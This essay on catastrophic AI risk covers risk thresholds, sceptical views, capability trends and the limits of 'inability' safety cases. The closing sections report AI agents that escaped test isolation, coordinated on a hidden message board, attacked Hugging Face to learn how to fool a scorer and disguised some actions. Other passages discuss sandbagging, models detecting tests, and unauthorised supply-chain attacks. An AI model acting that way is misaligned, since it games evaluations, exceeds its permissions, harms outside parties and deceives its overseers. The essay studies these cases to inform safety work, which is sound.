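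*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) separates the claim that success could be catastrophic into two parts. One is that a machine could be vastly better than people at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. The other is that its goals might conflict with human welfare unless developers make sure they don't. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so an AI wouldn't need to hate people to compete with them. As Evan Hubinger acknowledged, Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

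Developers might still succeed. The worse the results could be, the smaller that chance must be before people can safely ignore it.

### Multiplying two chances

The risk is the product of two probabilities:

P(disaster) = P(built) × P(disaster if built)

Suppose a sceptic is 90 percent sure that nobody will build superintelligence in the next few decades, and thinks that if somebody did, there would be a 10 percent chance of it killing everyone. The risk of everyone dying is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that NASA requires a crewed launch to have at most a 1 in 270 chance (about 0.37 percent) of killing the crew. The sceptic would therefore be accepting, for everyone on Earth, nearly three times the risk that NASA accepts for a few volunteers.

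Other people have set very different limits. Arthur Compton's limit for igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, Häggström reports, because he thinks AI might save people from other dangers. The table shows the highest chance of superintelligence being built that would keep the risk within each limit:

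| Chance of disaster if built | Aaronson (2%) | NASA (1 in 270) | Compton (3 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Any chance | 37% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 20% | 3.7% | 0.003% |
| 25% | 8% | 1.5% | 0.0012% |

If building superintelligence carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, a safety plan that relied on nobody building it would meet NASA's limit only if we were more than 96 percent sure that nobody would.

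These limits aren't strictly comparable. NASA's limit covers a single flight by people who agreed to go, and superintelligence could bring benefits large enough to justify more risk than a space flight would. But most people have never agreed to the risk from AI, and they may face it many times. Häggström warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, the total risk would pass 50 percent at the 35th release.

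Safety research and better security can lower the chance of disaster if superintelligence is built. Confidence that nobody will build it doesn't lower that chance or the chance that someone does build it, and it can raise the risk by persuading people not to prepare. A sceptic and a worried researcher could therefore agree on how likely developers are to succeed and still leave the world facing very different risks, depending on how each of them acted.

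A serious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. We have neither kind of evidence about superintelligence, so estimates of the danger often differ by a factor of ten or more. This is a good reason not to treat the sceptic's 1 percent as a measurement, but it is also a problem for anyone who relies on AI failing, because a person who thinks the chances are unknowable can't also be 96 percent sure that AI will fail.

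### AI as a normal technology

The objection about probabilities comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the strongest sceptical case. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing indefinitely, but doubt that this will cause people to lose control.

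A better model changes little until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. People adopt AI even more slowly in dangerous work, and for good reason. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. If AI spreads this slowly, people will have time to find many of its faults before they depend on it.

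Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They focus instead on power, the ability to change the world, which people have always gained by using better tools. They doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. For example, they predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, which makes them more useful than general optimism.

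Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For comparison, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements ruled it out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice that a system is badly misaligned before giving it much power. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly would soon be taken out of use. They see deceptive models as an engineering problem, which developers can work on by examining the models' internals and using other AI to detect deception.

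They advocate resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They want early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better AI for people who defend computer networks. These measures would help even if their predictions turned out to be wrong, whereas the bus driver in Russell's image has no plan for being wrong. They cautiously favour more competition and freely available models, but admit that both could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to be ready to change course.

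Their view also gives a reason not to prepare for superintelligence in particular. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, they claim that anything people do now would be aimed at the wrong target. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for factories, but not for computers. Preparation could even do harm. If governments allowed only a few companies to build powerful AI, one stolen model or undiscovered flaw could affect everyone, and fewer outsiders would be able to study the danger.

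The case is weakest in assuming that AI's risks come mainly from its use in the wider economy. A model inside a developer's own data centre can pose risks before hospitals or factories adopt it. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in one of OpenAI's own tests. AI that helps to build its successor also bypasses most of the slow steps Narayanan and Kapoor describe. However, the damage from the attack was limited and OpenAI tightened its safeguards afterwards, which is how a resilient system should respond.

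*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from May 2026, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

They are less worried about racing than most of the researchers who model it. They agree that companies in many industries have cut corners on safety, but think regulation usually ends the problem by making companies pay for the harm they do. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But after an accident by one driverless car, the regulator, the courts and the other companies can still respond, whereas a disaster that disabled those institutions would leave nobody to impose the penalty.

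### A sceptic who wants the companies stopped

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, is much more certain that the companies will fail. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to create superintelligence, and that nobody knows whether it is possible. He thinks it would take many new technical ideas, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. The companies answer that AI will find the missing ideas by itself, but he replies that futurists have been saying this since the 1960s.

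Russell agrees with much of this. In his 2024 talk he doubted that larger language models were the answer and said that researchers still lacked many basic concepts. He wants to prepare anyway, because somebody may find those concepts, as Szilard found the chain reaction. Newport's doubts about today's methods, like Rutherford's doubts about proton beams, may be correct and still be weak evidence about the methods that come next. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible is also not a reason to rule it out.

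Newport thinks people need protection from the attempt to build superintelligence even if it fails. He believes companies trying to win a race for humanity's future care less about the damage they do on the way. He compares OpenAI's experiments before the Hugging Face attack to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a contest. He expects more damage of that kind rather than human extinction, and wants somebody to intervene because he doubts the companies will reform themselves. His demand that they stop chasing superintelligence and build useful products would also slow the race.

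Newport and *AI as Normal Technology* reject different parts of Russell's argument. Newport thinks the companies have almost no chance of success. That makes preparing for superintelligence less urgent, but only someone sure enough to satisfy limits like those in the table could treat it as unnecessary. In the paper, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reject the claim that more capable AI would be catastrophic. If they are right, some preparations would be harmful, especially those that concentrate control of AI, but others, such as monitoring and audits, would still be worthwhile.

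### Whether progress is stalling

AI progress has continued in 2026, and by some measures it has sped up. One of these measures comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text or code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) measures how well models do this with log-perplexity, also called loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

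The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 to 40 and then 45 percent. These seemingly small changes came with large gains in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

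In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas relating loss to computing power would have predicted a slowdown.

The comparison is dramatic partly because the earlier period was so slow. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models still became much more capable, mainly because OpenAI trained them to reason before answering. Anyone who watched only pretraining could have wrongly concluded in 2025 that progress was stalling.

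So far, when one method of improving AI has reached a limit, developers have found another. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined, and linked the speed-up to reasoning models.

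Each of these measures has weaknesses. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, and that OpenAI admits it tested on only a small amount of data. Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) describes a problem with METR's best-known test, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human programmer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

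It is less clear how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. A model could also lead a quarter of the work without making the whole much faster, if people still had to do the slowest parts. METR (2026) cites reports that AI had made researchers two to four times as productive, but stresses how cautiously the reports present those figures.

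A direct test gave a more modest result. METR set six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task that volunteers had already spent almost two years improving. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each model could spend up to $10,000. The best two achieved speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 percent, and at least two others achieved no speed-up. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each percent, though METR considers that estimate very uncertain. This was one narrow task, and developers have released stronger models since, but it shows why fast progress in AI doesn't prove that AI is causing it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits its improvement in pretraining mainly to years of research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

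None of this shows how far away superintelligence is. Lanier objected in 2014 that people can't know they will soon reach a goal just because they are accelerating, if they don't know where it is. His objection is still a good reason to distrust precise dates and, equally, any promise that superintelligence is out of reach.

### How long there is to prepare

Forecasters tend to expect advanced AI later than the companies do, but within the lifetime of many people alive today. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2047. They answered in April and May, before the mathematical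 discoveries of the autumn. The milestone falls short of superintelligence, which might come later or never.

A distant date can justify waiting only if preparation is quick. Russell writes that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could predict how long the work would take.

Suppose it takes 15 years to learn how to control AI that outperforms top professionals, and to build institutions that make sure developers use what is learned. If the work starts now, it will be finished at the end of 2041, about eight years before the median expert expects such AI. Starting ten years from now would move the finish to the end of 2051, and the median expert thinks such AI is more likely than not to have arrived by then.

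## Relying on a model being too weak to do harm

Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can still feel safe today if current models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Similarly, parents can leave car keys within a toddler's reach without asking whether the child would drive responsibly, because a toddler can't drive. But they have to notice when the child gets big enough to drive.

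Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers largely relied on this argument for the models of the time. It was probably a good argument then, but how long it stays good depends on how well people can measure what a model can't do.

### Four arguments that a model is safe

Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation write safety cases for their equipment. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out how AI developers could do the same. A developer would have to show that the chance of a catastrophe over a set period of use is below an acceptable limit, such as 0.1 percent. It could use four kinds of argument:

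- **Inability:** the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.
- **Control:** the AI could not cause a catastrophe because of the restrictions and monitoring around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the AI could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge that the AI is safe.

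Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as AI became more powerful. Inability comes first because it is the simplest argument. A model that can't design a virus can't design one for a terrorist or in pursuit of its own goals, so nobody has to work out what those goals are or who is using the model. But developers are trying to make their models more capable, and the argument gets weaker each time they succeed.

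Capability thresholds rest on the same argument, because a developer leaves out the stronger safeguards on the grounds that the model can't yet do the harm they are meant to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer might make this argument explicit, by listing capability "red lines" and giving evidence that the model has not crossed any of them. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper doesn't claim that such a case would be sound.

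After a model crosses one capability threshold, its developer can still rely on it being too weak to cross the next. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released before Astra, High for cybersecurity but not Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, as Astra can, or if, given a general goal, it can invent a new way to attack a well-protected target and carry out the whole attack. OpenAI judged that Sol could do neither, so Sol didn't need the safeguards for Critical models.

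### The template, step by step

Goemans and colleagues, some of whom worked at AISI, wrote a template for arguing that a model can't make cyberattacks significantly more dangerous.

The developer starts with a harm scenario, which consists of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with some technical background but no expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer concentrates on the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. (This is more reliable for people than for AI models, which sometimes fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones.)

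Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they test it on substitute tasks. They typically use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. One set of challenges tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The developer needs evidence, from experts or experiments, that a model failing these challenges would also fail at the real attack.

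Next, the evaluators need a pass mark. Ideally, they have people with different levels of skill try the same challenges using only an internet search. In an invented example, non-experts solve 10 percent of the challenges and cybersecurity apprentices solve 40 percent. The model poses an unacceptable risk in this scenario if it helps non-experts reach 40 percent, because they then perform as well as apprentices, the next, more dangerous kind of attacker.

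The evaluators then run the tests. They can let the model work alone, give it occasional hints, or ask non-experts to work with it. In each case, they have to get the best performance they can from the model by giving it good tools and instructions, and sometimes extra training on similar tasks.

Goemans and colleagues recommend a margin because somebody else may later get more out of the model than the evaluators did. The margin also has to cover any improvement in the model before the evaluators test it again. In the invented example, the developer might add safeguards once non-experts using the model reach 25 percent, instead of waiting for 40.

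### What a series of failures can prove

Suppose a model tries to break into a test network ten times and fails every time. If its true chance of success in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest success rate that the failures can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

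| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that succeeds about once in every four attempts could still fail ten times in a row. Sixty failures in a row are much better evidence that a model is too weak, but an attacker can also try more than once. If the model's true success rate is 5 percent, someone who tries 60 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

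Real runs are also not fully independent. If the evaluators give the model a broken tool or a confusing instruction, it may fail for the same reason every time, and they would learn little more about its abilities from another thousand runs.

A long attack can make a model look weaker than it is, because one mistake can ruin the attempt. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and can't retry, it completes all 32 only 3 percent of the time, and ten runs would probably show no successes. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes the attack 72 percent of the time. Real models can retry, so these numbers exaggerate the effect, but a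 fairly small improvement in per-step reliability can still turn consistent failure into frequent success.

### How a model can be stronger than its test results

A model often does better when it has more time to think. Evaluators limit that time by capping the number of tokens the model can process in each run. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it set the cap at 100 million tokens and found that the model's performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could set a higher cap.

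A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They suggested training the model directly on examples of the task, which would make it hard for a model to keep hiding its ability. This check can fail if the examples are poor, or if the model would solve the task in a way the evaluators hadn't thought of.

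To sandbag strategically, a model has to recognise that it is being tested, and AI agents are getting good at this. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent in an isolated test environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still named the institute, identified one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It therefore had the information it would have needed to hide an ability, though the test doesn't show that it would have done so.

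People can also make a model more capable after its release by connecting it to better software, training it further or finding better ways of instructing it. Clymer and colleagues therefore require an inability argument to cover the whole period of use, including any changes made to the model in that time. This requirement is especially hard to meet for open-weight models, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Goemans and colleagues add that even a company able to withdraw a model has strong commercial reasons not to.

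The developer may improve the model too. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes tests of a newer version, which completed it in six. In three of ten attempts, the newer version also broke into Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that every earlier model had failed to breach. With so few attempts, luck could explain some of the difference between versions. Even so, anyone who had relied on models failing at Cooling Tower would soon have been wrong.

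A race makes all of these problems worse by cutting the time for testing. In 2025, for example, OpenAI was reported to have given some testers days instead of months. A company in a hurry can pay for more runs more easily than it can speed up the design of a good test. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on, which would make it look safer without anyone falsifying a result.

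Rapid progress also uses up the margin sooner. AISI rates models much as METR does, by the length of the cybersecurity tasks they can complete with 80 percent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's estimate of this length's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Suppose a developer's threshold is at eight-hour tasks and its best model can complete two-hour ones. The margin would last 16 months at the earlier rate and just over nine at the later one. AISI found that models released after February were improving even faster.

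### The network that no model was expected to break into

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended company, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

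On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that the two models had solved the Zero Energy simulation in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished; an unrelated technical problem cut short its twelfth. The formula for failures also works for successes, so 12 successes in 12 runs mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in these conditions is very likely at least 78 percent.

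Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the simulated company in the test kept its corporate, management and research systems separate, encrypted or signed its internal traffic, and ran automated software to detect attacks on its computers. The models had to obtain a scrambled form of the password for the main administrator account in the research network, which would give them control of its Windows systems. AISI told them only the goal. Unlike in its earlier ranges, it had not planted a way in, so the models formed hypotheses about the network's weaknesses, tested them, and built their own tools.

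GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A cap of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they succeeded, and the model would have looked much less capable.

Several of the test conditions made the attack easier than a real one:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with cyberattacks.
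- No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- Some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking in from outside.

Other conditions made the test harder. The models had no internet access, login details or human help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks better software around the models, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve them.

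The router mistake means the test mostly shows what the models can do once they are inside a network. AISI plans to run the next version from both inside and outside the network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could avoid a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. The simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

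The jump from Sol to Astra looks less sudden on a finer-grained test. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges based on real systems and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, an increase from 15 to 38 percent. On Zero Energy, the two models scored zero and 100 percent. Someone who saw only Sol's failures on Zero Energy could have thought it was far from succeeding.

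GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months when AISI published its results. OpenAI had already rated the model Critical before the release on the basis of its own tests, which counts in favour of testing. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI's results support OpenAI's rating for both models. The results also show how short-lived an inability argument can be. AISI had access to the models, government experts to consult and no product to sell, yet it expected the range to resist attack for much longer.

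### When inability is no longer enough

AISI anticipated this problem when it published the template in 2024. It thought that an inability argument was good evidence of safety for a model with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approached a threshold. If the threshold is 40 percent of the tasks and a model solves 2 percent, a small error matters little. If the model solves 35 percent, evaluators have to worry about whether the tasks represent real attacks, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is performing below its ability.

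Past that point, AISI expects developers to rely on safeguards as well. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. In practice, attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

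Safeguards still depend partly on the model being unable to do harm. Filters that stop people from misusing a model don't stop the model from causing harm by itself. AISI points out that the developer must therefore also argue that the model couldn't do so intentionally.

Safeguards are much weaker for open-weight models, because people who download a model can train it to stop refusing. AISI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and Haigh expects open models to match Astra during 2027. Testing Astra with its safeguards off gives a fairly good idea of what anyone could do with an open model that matches it.

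### When the search for a way to do harm comes up empty

Some alignment researchers object to relying on a model's inability to do harm, even when that inability has been measured correctly. Their version of the argument comes from Arbital, an online reference site where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and others explained ideas about AI safety in the 2010s. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows everything and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the result would be a disaster, only the AI's weakness keeps it from hurting people. He thinks designers should treat this as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to gain such power.

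Yudkowsky compares this with a flaw in a rocket's software that would make the engines explode if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the flaw even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because it would show that the program was handling some more general case wrongly.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* applies the same idea to how an AI searches for strategies to reach its goal. If its designers keep it off the internet only by disconnecting its computers, it may search for a way to get online, and their plan depends on that search finding nothing. They have to anticipate every strategy that a possibly superhuman search might consider. Under the principle, designers should build an AI that doesn't run such a search, and one that does is already faulty, even if everyone expects the search to fail.

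Suppose two models are each tested in 60 runs. One tries to escape from its test environment every time and fails, while the other never tries. Neither escapes, so an inability argument applies equally to both. But if both become more capable, the first is much more likely to escape. Evaluators should therefore count attempts as well as successes.

AISI has begun to find such attempts. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. AISI also disclosed that during one of its routine cybersecurity tests, AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Under Arbital's principle, these would be serious faults even if none of the attacks had worked.

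The principle helps less against misuse. In Zero Energy, the Astra models searched for a way into the network because AISI told them to. A perfectly obedient model would do the same for a criminal, so developers still need to know what their models can do.

The principle is also hard to put into practice. Yudkowsky writes as if designers decide what their program searches for, which isn't true of today's trained models. Arbital calls the principle a major open problem even for an AI that people could design from scratch. An AI that searches thoroughly for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to stay switched on. If its designers give it the goal of obeying its off switch, it may try to persuade people not to press the switch.

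Yudkowsky does accept that estimating an AI's real capabilities is reasonable, especially for designing backup measures. Designers could build an AI that doesn't want to contact the outside world without permission, and also put its hardware in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Arbital compares this to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but they wouldn't plan a meltdown just because they had a shell.

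On this view, a model's inability to do harm should be the backup safeguard, but the developers that Goemans and colleagues described in 2024 used it as their main safety argument. That was defensible while models were far below any dangerous level, because models that could do so little harm didn't need a second safeguard. It is much harder to defend for models close to that level, and nobody yet knows how to build the main safeguard that Yudkowsky wants.

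### Safety from the start of development

Specialists in the safety of aircraft, cars and nuclear plants have a different complaint, that AI developers start arguing about safety too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case should follow a system from the start of development until it goes out of use. Most work on AI safety cases concentrates on whether a finished model is ready for release. An airliner is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Without such decisions, an inability argument is only a report that the developer looked for problems and found none.

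The template by Goemans and colleagues divides cyberattacks into familiar types, which evaluators can test for, and new types that nobody has seen yet. The developer promises to watch for new types after release, update the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Feakins and colleagues also object that the template uses this promise as evidence that the model can't carry out new attacks, without an argument connecting the two. A plan to respond to attacks doesn't show that the model is incapable of them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm might happen before anyone could respond.

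This gap matters more now than it did in 2024, when Goemans and colleagues wrote that no language model release had led to a new type of cyberattack. The Astra models did original security research to break into Zero Energy, although stealing an administrator's password is not a new goal. Tests based on known attacks are least informative about a model that can invent new ones.

The criticism about timing is also strong. A safety case that began at release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Goemans and colleagues agreed that decisions before release, such as whether to train a model at all, were important, but left them out of the template.

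The comparison with aircraft has limits, because AI developers can't reliably predict which abilities a model will gain from training. They can still make some choices early. Feakins and colleagues mention, for example, changing a model's training so that it never learns how to help make chemical or biological weapons. In October 2026 AISI reported that one version of this, removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models that work with proteins, was effective but would not necessarily last if someone trained the model further.

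## Relying on a limited disaster to stop the race

When a model is more capable than its tests suggested, people may still hope that its first serious failure will be small enough to survive and alarming enough to make governments act. AI researchers call such a failure a warning shot.

Stuart Russell says he has heard a version of this hope from the head of an AI company. Whitworth quotes Russell's account of the conversation in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, an interview from late 2025. The executive, whom Russell would not name, thought that no company could leave the race on its own and that only governments could stop it. He didn't expect them to do so without "a Chernobyl-scale disaster", and considered such a disaster the best available outcome. The story is second-hand, and because the executive is unnamed, readers can't check it with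 him.

Even this best outcome would be terrible. Russell thinks such a disaster could kill thousands or millions of people. His examples include a small engineered pandemic and a global recession caused by an attack on financial markets.

There is a reasonable case that governments would respond to a limited disaster. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that governments find it hard to regulate a danger that is still theoretical, and that a demonstrated failure persuades many more people. Chernobyl only partly supports this expectation. Within five months of the 1986 accident, governments had adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. But the plant restarted its other reactors and ran the last one until December 2000.

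For a limited disaster to stop the AI race, four things have to happen:

- It comes before a disaster that people can't recover from.
- People trace it to AI.
- Rival companies and governments draw the same lesson from it.
- That lesson leads to rules that last.

If each of these had an 80 percent chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41 percent. The real chances are unknown, but an incident in the summer of 2026 gives some evidence about each.

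### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, without some of its usual safeguards. It meant to keep the AI agents away from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no person had told them to. They gained extensive access to its systems and took a limited amount of private data.

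Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

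They wanted to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had found a way to produce the right answers, but believed an automated scorer would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer did not check methods, so the attack did not improve their results.

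The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. A few refused to join the attack, but more than 90 percent of those active on their message board at the time took part. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators examined, agents had disguised some of their actions, although all the examples they found were small trials.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from the company and let it remove confidential information. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule this out. They also did not study how the behaviour arose in training.

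### Whether a warning comes in time

The attack came early enough for people to respond, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But the company had already missed smaller warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it and the tests resumed, but the people leading that response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

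An unrecoverable disaster may also come before a limited one. Suppose limited disasters have a hazard rate of 4 percent a year and unrecoverable ones a rate of 1 percent. The chance that a limited one comes first is 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent. If more capable AI raised the unrecoverable rate to 4 percent, that chance would fall to 50 percent.

More capable AI might also hide its failures better. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to deceive people. She thought agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months, and wasn't sure that another warning this clear would come in time. She knows the evidence well, but the investigation did not test her forecast.

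*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI without noticing. Powerful chips could spread, better algorithms could reduce the need for them, or a company could release a catastrophically dangerous model. A disaster after that point might convince everyone that AI should be restrained and still come too late for governments to do it.

### Whether people trace it to AI

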